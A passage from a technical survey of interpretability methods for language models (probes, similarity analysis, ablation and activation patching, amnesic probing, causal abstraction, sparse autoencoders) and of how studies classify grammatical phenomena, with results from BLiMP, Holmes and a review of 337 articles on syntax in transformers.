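where the Levenshtein distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. "Cat" and "cats" differ by one insertion and the longer word has four phonemes, so their similarity is 0.75.

At the global scale, both methods separated the trained networks from the untrained ones. At the local scale, the results were much less clear:

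| Method | Transformer | Recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Local probe | Clear separation | Weak separation |
| Local RSA | Low scores, poor separation | Low scores, poor separation |
| Global probe | Clear separation | Clear separation |
| Global RSA | Clear separation | Clear separation |

If the study had used only the local probe, the standard method in this field, training would have seemed to hardly affect how recurrent networks encode phonemes. Chrupała and colleagues explain that random recurrent weights mix in nearby context, which helps the probe, as also happens in the untrained version of ELMo. A transformer with random weights mixes all the moments of the utterance at once, so its higher layers gain no such advantage. Averaging over the utterance removes the random recurrent networks' advantage because their activations average out to nearly zero.

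Local RSA may have failed for a technical reason. Two random moments rarely belong to the same phoneme, and a correlation with such an unbalanced yes-or-no variable has a restricted range. The low scores are therefore poor evidence that the networks do not represent phonemes. Global RSA may be confounded in the network trained with images, because captions of similar pictures contain similar words. Chrupała and colleagues calculated how much the activations improved the prediction of string similarity after controlling for the similarity of the pictures. The improvement was still substantial in the top recurrent layers.

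Alishahi and colleagues' earlier study of phonemes did not include an untrained copy of its network, so nobody can tell how much of the network's phoneme score came from training. The other studies of this kind that Chrupała and colleagues review did not include an untrained network either. The earlier study found phonemes most clearly in the first two of five recurrent layers, whereas most of the newer tests on the image-matching network found them most clearly in the third and fourth of four. These results do not contradict each other, because the two networks differ in design and training data.

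## Interventions and features found without labels

Probes and similarity measures describe a network's activations without changing them, so they cannot show that the model uses the information they detect. Interventions can show this because they change an activation and measure the effect on the output. Belinkov and Glass's main table includes no interventions. It also has no obvious place for methods that search for features without specifying a linguistic property beforehand, because one of its three columns lists the property.

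### Ablation and patching

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) uses pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators". Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 0.40 and "are" 0.05 after the singular sentence, and a researcher wants to know what one attention head contributes.

In an ablation, the researcher replaces the head's output with zeros, or with its average over many sentences, and runs the rest of the network as usual. Suppose that "is" now gets 0.20 and "are" 0.10. In activation patching, the researcher first runs the plural sentence and records the head's output, then runs the singular sentence with the recorded output in place of the head's own. Suppose that this gives "is" 0.04 and "are" 0.32. Arora and colleagues measure the change with a log odds-ratio,

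$$\Delta = \ln\!\left(\frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})}\cdot\frac{p'(\text{are})}{p'(\text{is})}\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability before the intervention and $p'$ the probability after it. A value of 0 means no effect. The ablation scores $\ln(8 \times 0.5) = 1.4$ and the patch $\ln(8 \times 8) = 4.2$. After the ablation the model still prefers "is", only less strongly, which could happen if the head did something generally useful. The patch makes the model prefer "are", so the head must carry information about number.

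One can also compare the patch with a complete switch. If the plural sentence gives "are" a probability of 0.48 and "is" 0.03, the switch would score $\ln(8 \times 16) = 4.9$, and patching this one head achieves 86% of that. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), a study of agreement in several languages, uses a measure of this kind called "minimal-pair recovery".

Results from a single pair of verb forms can be misleading. Solinsky and Pakhomov warn that an intervention that shifts "is" and "are" may also involve the progressive ("is going"), and one that shifts "has" and "have" may also involve the perfect ("has gone"). They therefore combine 367 pairs of verb forms, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds up the probabilities of about 1,100 pairs.

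*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) used patching to trace grammatical number through Google's Gemma 2B. In the early layers, patching the subject noun was enough to change the verb. At layer 13, attention carried the information to the last word of the prompt, mostly through a single head. This head wrote number along one direction, and a neuron in the same layer's feed-forward block responded to that direction. Positive values of the neuron promoted plural forms such as "are" and "were", and negative values promoted "is" and "has". Another head, in layer 17, worked against the correct verb.

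The same head and neuron were active in Spanish. Ferrando and Costa-jussà added the direction they had found with English sentences to the head's output on Spanish sentences. The model switched from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. The other likely next words stayed mostly the same. Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each also have one head that writes grammatical number along a single direction, although in Gemma 2 2B the English direction completely reversed the number of Spanish verbs only after plural subjects. All three models come from the same developer, so the results do not show that other model families work this way.

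A common objection to interventions is that they create states that no sentence would produce. Setting a head's output to zero, or adding a long vector to it, may push it far outside its normal range. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore base the tests in *MIB* on patching, which only inserts values that the component takes for some real input. This answers only part of the objection, because the rest of the network is still processing a different sentence, and the combination may be one that no real input produces. It also helps to check, as Solinsky and Pakhomov did, whether a feature normally takes different values after singular and plural subjects, because this requires no intervention.

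### Correcting a state and removing a property

The two best-known early studies both started from probes and came to apparently opposite conclusions. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, studied an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units. When this model went on to choose the wrong verb, number was often already hard to read from its states at the subject, before any distracting noun had appeared. They therefore stopped the model just after the subject and had a probe predict the verb's number. Then they changed the activations slightly, in the direction that reduced the probe's error $L$ for the correct number $z$:

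$$h' = h - \eta\,\frac{\partial L(h,z)}{\partial h}, \qquad \eta = 0.5.$$

The model then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", it originally gave the wrong form "suggest" a slightly higher log-probability (−5.70) than "suggests" (−5.75). After the correction, the values were −6.44 for "suggest" and −5.69 for "suggests". The correction shifted the log-odds by 0.80 towards the correct form, almost entirely by making the wrong form less likely. The log-probabilities of the words in between hardly changed.

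Accuracy on a test of long-distance agreement rose from 78.1% to 85.4% for natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% for nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The second gain is better evidence because it amounts to 18 of 369 sentences, while the first amounts to only three of 41. The researchers supplied the correct grammatical number (singular or plural) each time, so the model had not become better at grammar by itself. But arbitrary damage to the model would be unlikely to improve agreement, so the probe must have found activations that the model uses.

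Giulianelli and colleagues also compared the model's general performance with and without the correction and found no strong difference. They gave figures for only one example sentence, which may be why Belinkov and Glass wrote that the paper did not report other effects.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information instead of adding it. They repeatedly projected a property out of BERT's final vectors (a method Lasri and colleagues later applied to grammatical number) until no linear classifier could predict the property better than by always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Without any removal, BERT was right 94% of the time because the words were visible in the input.

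| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal (%) | After removing as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
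| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The random directions control for the damage that any removal does. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. Performance recovered for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 74%, so removing dependency labels had destroyed other information too.

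A probe could detect the start and end of phrases well, yet BERT predicted words just as accurately without this information. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the drop in word-prediction accuracy. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a high probe score does not imply that the model uses the property.

They repeated the experiment with each target word masked, which is closer to how BERT was trained. Removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered overall accuracy from 57% to 33%, but the effect depended heavily on the kind of word. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. BERT often replaced grammatical words with content words, for example "and" with "rotate".

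The two conclusions are compatible, although Belinkov presents them as contrary. Giulianelli and colleagues showed that probes can find something the model uses, and Elazar and colleagues showed that they do not always do so. The experiments also differed in ways that made these results more likely. Giulianelli and colleagues changed number and tested a choice that depends on number. Elazar and colleagues measured the prediction of all words, most of which may not depend on where a phrase begins. They also intervened in the last layer, where the model may no longer use phrase boundaries. When they removed this information from earlier layers, with the target words masked, word prediction got worse, most of all in layers 5 to 7, so "unused" in the table means unused after the final layer.

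### Damage and repair

Removing 738 directions from a vector of 768 numbers leaves very little of it. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments with this method and two gentler ones, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection takes the average vector of each class, subtracts the average of all the other classes, and removes the resulting direction, so it removes 41 directions for 41 dependency labels. LEACE is proven to prevent any linear classifier from recovering the property. The table gives the percentage of words that BERT still predicted correctly, with the result for random directions in brackets.

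| Method | Dependency labels | Fine-grained part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative removal | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

For two of the three properties, iteratively removing random directions did more harm than removing the targeted ones, so the experiment gave no evidence that BERT uses those two properties. The two gentler methods do give such evidence, because removing random directions with them does little harm. But the loss from removing dependency labels shrinks from 85 points to 15 or 7, so most of the original effect was damage to other information. The two smaller estimates differ by a factor of two, so the exact size of the loss is not very informative.

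All three methods leave any non-linear encoding of the property in place. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had no data for phrase boundaries and did not retest the claim that BERT ignores them.

A network can also compensate when a researcher removes information or a component. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points, so later layers had evidently rebuilt much of the information. Similarly, when a researcher ablates one attention head, another may act as a backup, and the ablation then understates what the first head normally does. One remedy is to ablate several components together. Another is to multiply a head's output by the unembedding matrix, as Ferrando and Costa-jussà did to measure how much a head contributes directly to predicting "is" or "are". This doesn't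 change the network, so it doesn't trigger a backup, but it misses whatever the head contributes through later layers.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Patching becomes a stricter test when the researcher predicts the result. Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that a model follows this algorithm: find the subject, store its grammatical number as $N$, and choose a verb form that matches $N$. The researcher can run the algorithm on "The author near the senators", set $N$ to the value from "The authors near the senators", and get "are". If a component of the network stores the same information as $N$, replacing its activation on the first sentence with its activation on the second should also produce "are". This replacement is called an interchange intervention. If the algorithm and the network give the same outputs over many such interventions, the algorithm is a causal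 abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

Swapping the whole final vector at the last word would pass the test above, because it replaces the model's entire prediction. A source sentence such as "The dogs in the park" might make a better test, because a component that holds only grammatical number should then turn "is" into "are" without making "bark" more likely.

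Number may also lie along a direction that runs across many neurons. In that case, researchers swap only the part of the vector along a direction $\theta$ of length 1:

$$h_b' = h_b + \left(\theta^{\top}h_s - \theta^{\top}h_b\right)\theta.$$

Here $h_b$ is the vector from the sentence the model is processing and $h_s$ is the vector from the other sentence. If $h_b = (3, 1)$, $h_s = (-2, 4)$ and $\theta = (1, 0)$, the result is $(-2, 1)$, with the first number taken from $h_s$ and the second from $h_b$.

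### Two benchmarks

Arora and colleagues compared seven ways of finding $\theta$ on 29 English tasks, most of them about syntax, in Pythia models of different sizes. One simple method uses a linear probe's weight vector as $\theta$, and another uses the difference between the average vectors of the two classes. Distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts $\theta$ until the swap produces the desired next word.

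DAS is flexible enough to also make a model produce arbitrary input-output pairings. This is the causal counterpart of a probe memorising random labels. Arora and colleagues adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to correct for this. The table shows average log odds-ratios before and after the correction.

| Source of the direction | Effect, 70M | Effect, 6.9B | Selectivity, 70M | Selectivity, 6.9B |
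|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 7.60 | 9.95 | 2.87 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 2.70 | 3.42 | 2.86 | 3.79 |
| Difference of averages | 2.12 | 2.91 | 2.15 | 2.85 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

DAS scores much higher than the linear probe before the correction, but the probe scores higher afterwards in every model with at least 160 million parameters. Even without the correction, the probe's effect is 3.42, which means that the odds between the two continuations change about 30-fold. The probe was trained without the model's output, so this supports Giulianelli and colleagues' view that probes can find what a model uses.

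Arora and colleagues also tracked how a one-billion-parameter Pythia model learned two harder phenomena during training. The first was the use of words such as "any", which need a negation or something similar before them. The second was the link between a question word and the gap it fills later in the sentence. The mechanisms for both appeared in distinct stages rather than gradually.

*MIB* covers four tasks: arithmetic, two kinds of multiple-choice questions, and completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary". One half of the benchmark tests methods for finding a circuit, a set of components and connections that together perform a task. Mueller and colleagues keep the circuit, ablate everything else, and measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. They repeat this for circuits of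 many sizes so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice of size. The best methods either estimated the effect of each patch from gradients or learned which components could be switched off.

Gradients save a lot of computation, but they describe only the effects of tiny changes. When Solinsky and Pakhomov searched by gradient in sentences like "The man in the park", they found three features that mark plural nouns. The same search in sentences like "The man that the dog" found only one of them, although the other two had strong effects there when the researchers actually changed them.

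The other half of *MIB* compares methods for isolating a variable such as $N$. DAS performed best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the plain entries of the hidden vector. This was disappointing for sparse autoencoders, the most popular way of finding features without labels, but the ranking may not carry over to grammar because none of the four tasks is about agreement.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

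Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. Solinsky and Pakhomov mention one in an image network that responds to both lipstick and wild boars. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* gives the usual explanation, superposition: a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of feature values $a$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

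$$a = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d\,a + b_d.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights to make $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$ small over a large amount of text, while the language model stays fixed. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, so $\hat h$ is a weighted sum of a few directions. Without the limit on active features, the autoencoder could copy the vector's entries and learn nothing. Some versions penalize the sum of the feature values instead of using TopK. Since TopK gives no training signal to features it never selects, Solinsky and Pakhomov periodically trained these "dead" features to rebuild the vector by themselves.

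Researchers name a feature by looking for what the passages that activate it most strongly have in common. For instance, one of 34 million features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet was active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers found it without first labeling passages about the bridge, which a probe would have required.

The choice of property comes back, however, when someone wants to study a particular part of grammar. Solinsky and Pakhomov searched their features for those that separate singular from plural nouns, using Cliff's delta,

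$$\delta = P(a_{\text{pl}} > a_{\text{sg}}) - P(a_{\text{pl}} < a_{\text{sg}}),$$

where $a_{\text{pl}}$ and $a_{\text{sg}}$ are a feature's values on a random plural and a random singular noun. A score of 1 means that every plural noun has a higher value than every singular one. This requires labelled nouns, just as a probe does. The difference is that the labels select a feature and play no part in creating it.

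### Number features and random networks

Some features were narrower than standard grammatical categories. In Pythia-70m, one feature marked plural nouns in general, another marked mainly animate ones, and a third, in the word embeddings, marked mainly nouns for people, such as "children". A feature later in the model promoted plural verbs only when other words stood between the subject and the verb. A probe for "plural" would have combined these into one category.

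Lowering the general plural feature on plural nouns changed the verb more easily than raising it on singular nouns, and features for the singular had weaker effects. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. They found similar results in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The neuron that Ferrando and Costa-jussà found in Gemma 2B looks more symmetrical, with plural at one end and singular at the other. But that neuron helps choose the verb, and a model could mark number differently on nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov's method may also contribute to the difference, because its feature values cannot be negative, so a single feature cannot represent both ends of such a scale.

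Barez and colleagues list several problems with autoencoders, including dead features, duplicates, concepts that split over several features, and features that change with the random seed used in training. Heap and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic doubt, having found that autoencoders produce interpretable-looking features even from transformers with random weights. Even an untrained network preserves information about which word it is processing, as probing experiments on an untrained ELMo showed. An easily named feature, such as one active only on "bridge", may therefore reflect the input text rather than anything the model has learned.

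An untrained network is therefore a necessary baseline here, as it is for probes. It is probably less likely to produce a feature that covers hundreds of plural nouns, because random embeddings give "dogs" and "children" nothing in common. Interventions provide a further check. Solinsky and Pakhomov point out that features in an untrained model also affect its output, but without any pattern that a person could recognise. If intervening on a feature consistently turns singular verbs into plural ones, that effect is evidence that a readable label alone cannot provide.

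### Descriptions in plain language

Other recent methods have a language model describe activations in words. Barez and colleagues discuss two of them. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the model's processing of a different prompt, such as one that asks for a description, and the model's continuation serves as the explanation. LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about activations, so a researcher could ask it whether the subject of a sentence is plural.

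These methods need no fixed list of properties and can give answers more specific than a label. But the describing model may produce a plausible answer from its general knowledge of language, much as a powerful probe can compute a property itself. Even a correct description shows only that the information was available, not that the original model uses it.

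## Sorting studies by linguistic phenomenon

Nearly every study in the survey tables starts from a chosen linguistic property, such as number, tense or syntactic depth, which the table lists in its phenomenon column. Researchers define these categories differently, even though they look like the standard divisions of grammar. One scheme may count as syntax what another counts as semantics.

### From sentence length to accent

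Belinkov and Glass order linguistic properties roughly from basic to abstract, starting with sentence length and word order, then morphology (the forms of words), then syntax and semantics. They list separate properties for speech models, such as phonemes and accent. Later schemes add discourse, which covers relations across sentences, such as when two phrases refer to the same person.

Labels for some of these properties are much harder to obtain than others. A program can count the words in a sentence, or swap two neighbouring words to create examples of wrong order. Labels for part of speech and syntax trees require an annotated corpus, but several large ones exist for English. Annotating the rhetorical structure of a text, such as which passage is the conclusion of which argument, takes much more time and money. The number of studies in a category therefore depends partly on how easily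 researchers can get labels for it.

### BLiMP's twelve categories

Linguists have no agreed list of core phenomena, so for BLiMP, Warstadt and colleagues looked for topics that recur in syntax textbooks. They kept the ones that a template could turn into minimal pairs whose two sentences are equal in length and differ by at most one vocabulary item. This gave them 67 sets of pairs in 12 categories. In the table, the unacceptable version is in brackets, and the last three columns give the percentage of pairs that an LSTM, GPT-2 and individual human judges got right.

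| Category | Sets | Example | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | 2 | Many girls insulted themselves [herself] | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Argument structure | 9 | Rose wasn't disturbing [boasting] Mark | 73.2 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Binding | 7 | Carlos said that Lori helped him [himself] | 73.5 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Control and raising | 5 | There was bound [unable] to be a fish escaping | 67.0 | 80.5 | 83.9 |
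| Determiner–noun agreement | 8 | Rachelle had bought that chair [chairs] | 85.4 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Ellipsis | 2 | Brad passed one big museum and Eva passed several [one museum … several big] | 67.6 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| Filler–gap | 7 | Brett knew what [that] many waiters find | 73.9 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Irregular forms | 2 | Aaron broke [broken] the unicycle | 89.1 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Island effects | 8 | Whose hat should Tonya wear? [Whose should Tonya wear hat?] | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
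| NPI licensing | 7 | The truck has clearly [ever] tipped over | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers | 4 | No boy knew fewer than [at most] six guys | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 6 | These casseroles disgust [disgusts] Kayla | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |

In a filler–gap dependency, a word such as "what" stands for something missing later in the sentence, such as the object of "find" in "What did she find?" Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot move out of. Negative polarity items (NPIs) such as "ever" need a negation, a question or a word like "only" to be acceptable. Control and raising concern words that take an infinitive. Only some of these words allow the empty subject "there".

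Several categories cover less than their names suggest. Leaving out words usually makes a sentence shorter, so the ellipsis sets contain only special cases in which the two versions have the same length. The binding sets test only the rule for reflexives such as "himself", because the rules for other pronouns and for names depend on who the writer means, which a plain sentence does not mark. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the templates for producing implausible sentences with little structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues admit that "Sam ran around some glaciers" is odd but point out that both sentences in such a pair are equally odd, so a difference in probability should still come from the grammar.

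Papers disagree on the number of categories. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) gives 13. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles on syntax in transformers, refers to 11 in the main text but lists 12 in an appendix. The BLiMP paper has 12, which together contain 67 datasets.

A category's average can hide opposite results. The LSTM averaged 51.7% on NPIs, which is close to chance, but its scores on the seven sets range from 2% to 100%. It almost never preferred "Should Monica ever grin?" to "Monica should ever grin", perhaps because the Wikipedia text it learned from contains few questions. It chose "Only Bill would ever complain" over the version with "Even" 93% of the time. In two of the filler–gap sets, it scored 97% where "that" was correct and 14% where a question word was correct, so it seems to have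 preferred "that" almost regardless of whether the sentence had a gap. Warstadt and colleagues therefore advise against drawing conclusions about a grammatical concept from a single set.

They also retrained the LSTM and Transformer-XL, another transformer, on samples of different sizes. Each doubling of the text raised the LSTM's score by about 6 points for anaphor agreement but only 0.4 for islands. They estimated that, at that rate, the two models would need well over $10^{20}$ words to reach human performance on the hardest categories. This was too pessimistic for language models in general. GPT-2 was trained on about 80 times as much text as Transformer-XL. By the trend, that should have added two or three points on islands, but GPT-2 scored 70.6% and Transformer-XL 48.4%.

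### The five types in Holmes

BLiMP tests which sentence a model prefers. Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues built *Holmes* (2024) to test models' representations with linear probes. They searched about 28,000 papers, published between 2015 and August 2023, for the words "probe" and "probing", and found 274 relevant studies. These studies covered 289 tasks and 161 models, but very unevenly. They tested BERT on 72% of the tasks, but tested only 23% of the models on part of speech, the most popular task.

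Holmes contains 208 English datasets for 66 phenomena, in five types:

- Morphology (19 datasets) includes agreement and irregular forms.
- Syntax (75) includes part of speech, tree depth and most of BLiMP's categories.
- Semantics (67) includes word meaning, semantic roles, tense and metaphor.
- Reasoning (19) includes negation, speculation and comparisons of age or size.
- Discourse (28) includes coreference and rhetorical structure.

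Waldis and colleagues generally kept each phenomenon in the category the original study had given it, if there was one. Main-clause tense is semantic in Holmes because the researchers who created the task in 2018 classified it that way, although Waldis and colleagues note that one could also test tense as syntax. Sentence length and the subject's grammatical number are under syntax, while subject–verb agreement, which depends on that number, is under morphology.

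*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) also uses the five types, which it takes from FlashHolmes, a version of the benchmark that needs less compute. The paper's dataset counts for the types add up to 208, the size of the full benchmark, although FlashHolmes leaves out 18 datasets that require a licence.

Across 59 models, the probes scored higher on morphology and syntax than on the other three types. Waldis and colleagues suggest that this is because morphology and syntax often depend on neighbouring words, whereas a rhetorical relation may connect distant passages. That is plausible, but some tasks are also harder for the probe than others. Probes scored around 0.3 on average on tasks with many labels, such as part of speech, and between 0.6 and 0.9 on simple yes-or-no tasks. The average for a type therefore depends on its mix of tasks as well as on what the models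 represent.

Holmes also reuses all 67 BLiMP sets, but trains a probe to label each sentence as acceptable or unacceptable. "Island effects" therefore refers to much the same sentences in both benchmarks but to a different test. Waldis and colleagues compared their probes with a third test, which prompts a model to choose the better sentence. For 40 open models and 22 of the BLiMP sets, the rankings from probing and prompting were practically unrelated (a correlation of 0.05). Most of the prompted scores were below chance, so they probably reflect how badly the models followed instructions more than what they had learned about grammar.

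### Borders that move

Graichen and colleagues built their categories from the terms in the articles, which they grouped under 11 labels that linguists and computer scientists would both recognise: agreement and feature-checking; part of speech and other lexical properties; dependency parsing and constituency; hierarchical structure; word order; argument structure and constructions; binding and coreference; negation and NPIs; ellipsis and filler–gap dependencies; typology; and benchmarks. The last two are not phenomena in the usual sense, because typology concerns variation between languages and "benchmarks" covers studies that report a combined score for several phenomena.

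| Phenomenon | BLiMP | Holmes | Graichen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | Own category, discussed as morphology | Morphology | Agreement and feature-checking |
| NPIs | Own category, discussed as semantics | Syntax | Negation and NPIs, on the border of syntax and semantics |
| Negation | Only as a context for other phenomena | Reasoning | Same category as NPIs |
| Reflexives | Anaphor agreement and binding | Morphology and syntax | Binding and coreference |
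| Coreference | Not covered | Discourse | Same category as reflexives |
| Passive | Part of argument structure | Semantics | Argument structure and constructions |

Negative polarity items (NPIs) such as "ever" are hard to classify because their use depends on both meaning and sentence structure. The word "only" or a negation has to be present and in the right position. Graichen and colleagues write that Holmes treats NPI licensing as semantics, but the dataset descriptions in Holmes's appendix list it under syntax.

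Whether a phenomenon is classed as syntax or semantics can change a conclusion. The discussion in the BLiMP paper counts negative polarity items (NPIs) and quantifiers as semantics. If argument structure, binding, control and raising, ellipsis, filler–gap and islands count as syntax, the LSTM averages 66.7% over the syntax sets and 56.4% over the semantics sets, so it seems to have learned much more about syntax. Moving NPIs to syntax nearly eliminates the difference, with averages of 64.3% for syntax and 64.5% for semantics.

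### A review of 337 articles

Graichen and colleagues wanted to know what transformers learn about syntax from predicting words. They searched Google Scholar and followed the references and citations of six earlier reviews, which gave them 636 candidates up to the end of July 2025. They excluded theses, blog posts, papers without experiments, studies that did not test syntax, and studies that dealt mainly with other kinds of network or with encoder–decoder systems such as translators. The last criterion would exclude most of the work in Belinkov and Glass's main table, since it concerns recurrent networks and translation systems.

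The database has 32 variables for the 337 remaining articles, and 3,074 individual results. Graichen and colleagues used AI tools to help extract a few of the variables. They corrected all the entries for phenomenon by hand. In a sample of 50 papers, they found that the entries for test material were 97% accurate and those for method 93%. They did not have a second person code the articles independently, because they regarded the work as extracting stated facts. That is reasonable for the name of a model, but less so for the phenomenon, because other researchers draw the borders between phenomena so differently.

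The literature concentrates on a few models, languages and phenomena. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants included. Of the articles, 69% test only English and 91% include it, while 62% deal with a single category and 24% with two. Agreement, part of speech and syntax trees get far more attention than binding, negation, ellipsis or filler–gap dependencies. Only 42 studies used a benchmark, and 29 of these used BLiMP.

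Methods also vary with the phenomenon. Most studies of part of speech and syntax trees, for which annotated text is available, use probing, while most studies of negative polarity items and binding test model behaviour. A comparison between part of speech and binding across the literature is therefore partly a comparison between probes and minimal-pair tests.

Graichen and colleagues report that 81% of methods are purely observational, which leaves 19% that use interventions. They seem to mean 19% of all the studies, but they don't state the denominator, and their coding scheme records the use of interventions only for the 140 papers they class as mechanistic. The 19% would be about 64 of all 337 studies, or about 27 of the 140 mechanistic ones.

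### Scores by phenomenon

Graichen and colleagues first hoped to use the whole database to summarise what transformers have learned about each phenomenon, but the studies were too different to combine. For English, they therefore relied on BLiMP scores from 25 papers. The average was 72%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-2 had already reached 81.5% in 2019, so the average doesn't show what the best models can do. It reflects which models researchers chose to test, including some very small ones.

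Only 11 of the 25 papers reported scores by category. The median score was above 85% for all three kinds of agreement and below 75% for binding, argument structure, NPIs, control and raising, quantifiers and islands. Graichen and colleagues conclude that transformers handle formal relations better than phenomena on the border with semantics. Ellipsis is an exception, since several models match or beat people on it, but BLiMP's special cases may be easy.

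Models that do well in one category tend to do well in the others. The average rank correlation between categories was 0.58, so a given pair of models ranked in the same order in two categories about 79% of the time. Quantifiers were the clearest exception. RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, was the best model and matched or beat people in seven of the 11 categories compared.

In a regression on 134 average scores, left-to-right models such as GPT-2 scored about nine points lower than bidirectional models such as BERT trained on the same amount of data. Small bidirectional models also did better in Holmes, where they won 52% of their comparisons with other models, while small left-to-right models won 21%. But the BLiMP papers include no bidirectional models above a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for models as large as those now in use.

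A second regression used 1,577 accuracy scores from outside the benchmarks and included other languages. The direction of reading made no significant difference. Compared with the regression's reference category, accuracy was 12 points higher for part of speech and 11 points higher for agreement, but 9 points lower both for argument structure and for negation and NPIs. Binding and filler–gap dependencies did not differ significantly from the reference category, which fits less well with the idea that phenomena bordering on semantics are hard in general.

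### Probes succeed almost everywhere

For probes, by contrast, success rates hardly varied between phenomena. Of the 147 probing studies that Graichen and colleagues coded, 85% reported that the probes recovered syntactic information. Of the 140 mechanistic papers, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge, again with no obvious differences between phenomena, although few dealt with the border between syntax and semantics. Both percentages are probably too high because positive results are easier to publish.

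Graichen and colleagues see the mismatch between probe results and behavioural scores as evidence that a successful probe does not reliably measure how well a model represents or uses a property. They cite Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of probes with grammatical behaviour in 32 models. Earlier work found a similar mismatch. Argument structure was one of the strongest areas for classifiers trained to judge acceptability on top of several models, but one of the weaker areas in BLiMP, which involves no training on labelled sentences. Warstadt and colleagues point out that the classifiers' data contained many sentences about argument structure. The classifiers may have learned a distinction from those sentences that the models did not apply by themselves.

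However, part of the mismatch may come from the coding. BLiMP scores range from 0 to 100, while a probing study counts only as a success, a failure or a mixed result. A probe with 75% accuracy and one with 97% could both count as successes, so two phenomena could have the same share of successes even if one is much harder to extract. Holmes, which compares actual scores, does find differences between its types. A fairer test would use the same sentences and models for both methods and compare the scores set by set.

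Until someone does this on a large scale, it is safer to read each phenomenon in a table together with the method used to study it. For example, a row that lists binding with a probing classifier is poor evidence that the model gets binding right.

Fifty-six of the studies also report which layers their probes did best on, most often the middle ones. According to Graichen and colleagues, a 2025 review by López-Otal and colleagues came to the same conclusion, and also found that some attention heads and groups of neurons specialise in particular syntactic relations. Studies draw the line between middle and upper layers differently, and most describe syntax as easier to extract from the middle layers, not as absent elsewhere. Holmes probes only the last layer, so its scores may understate what a model encodes about syntax. They may also put some designs at a disadvantage if the last layers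 of those designs are more specialised for predicting the next word.

### Other languages and properties nobody chose

The second regression also included how well digital resources support a language, on a five-level scale. Each step up added 6.5 percentage points of accuracy, for a total of 26 points from the bottom level to the top. This is more than the 21 points between the easiest and the hardest phenomenon. The estimate is rough because studies of different languages use different tests. One may test agreement between neighbouring words, and another agreement across a long clause.

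Minimal pairs can make the tests more alike. A set of more than 128,000 pairs covers agreement between subjects and their verbs or participles in 101 languages. In tests of 42 models, scores depended strongly on model size and on how common the language was in the training data. The models learned agreement during their initial training on text, and the later training that turns a model into an assistant sometimes made them worse at it.

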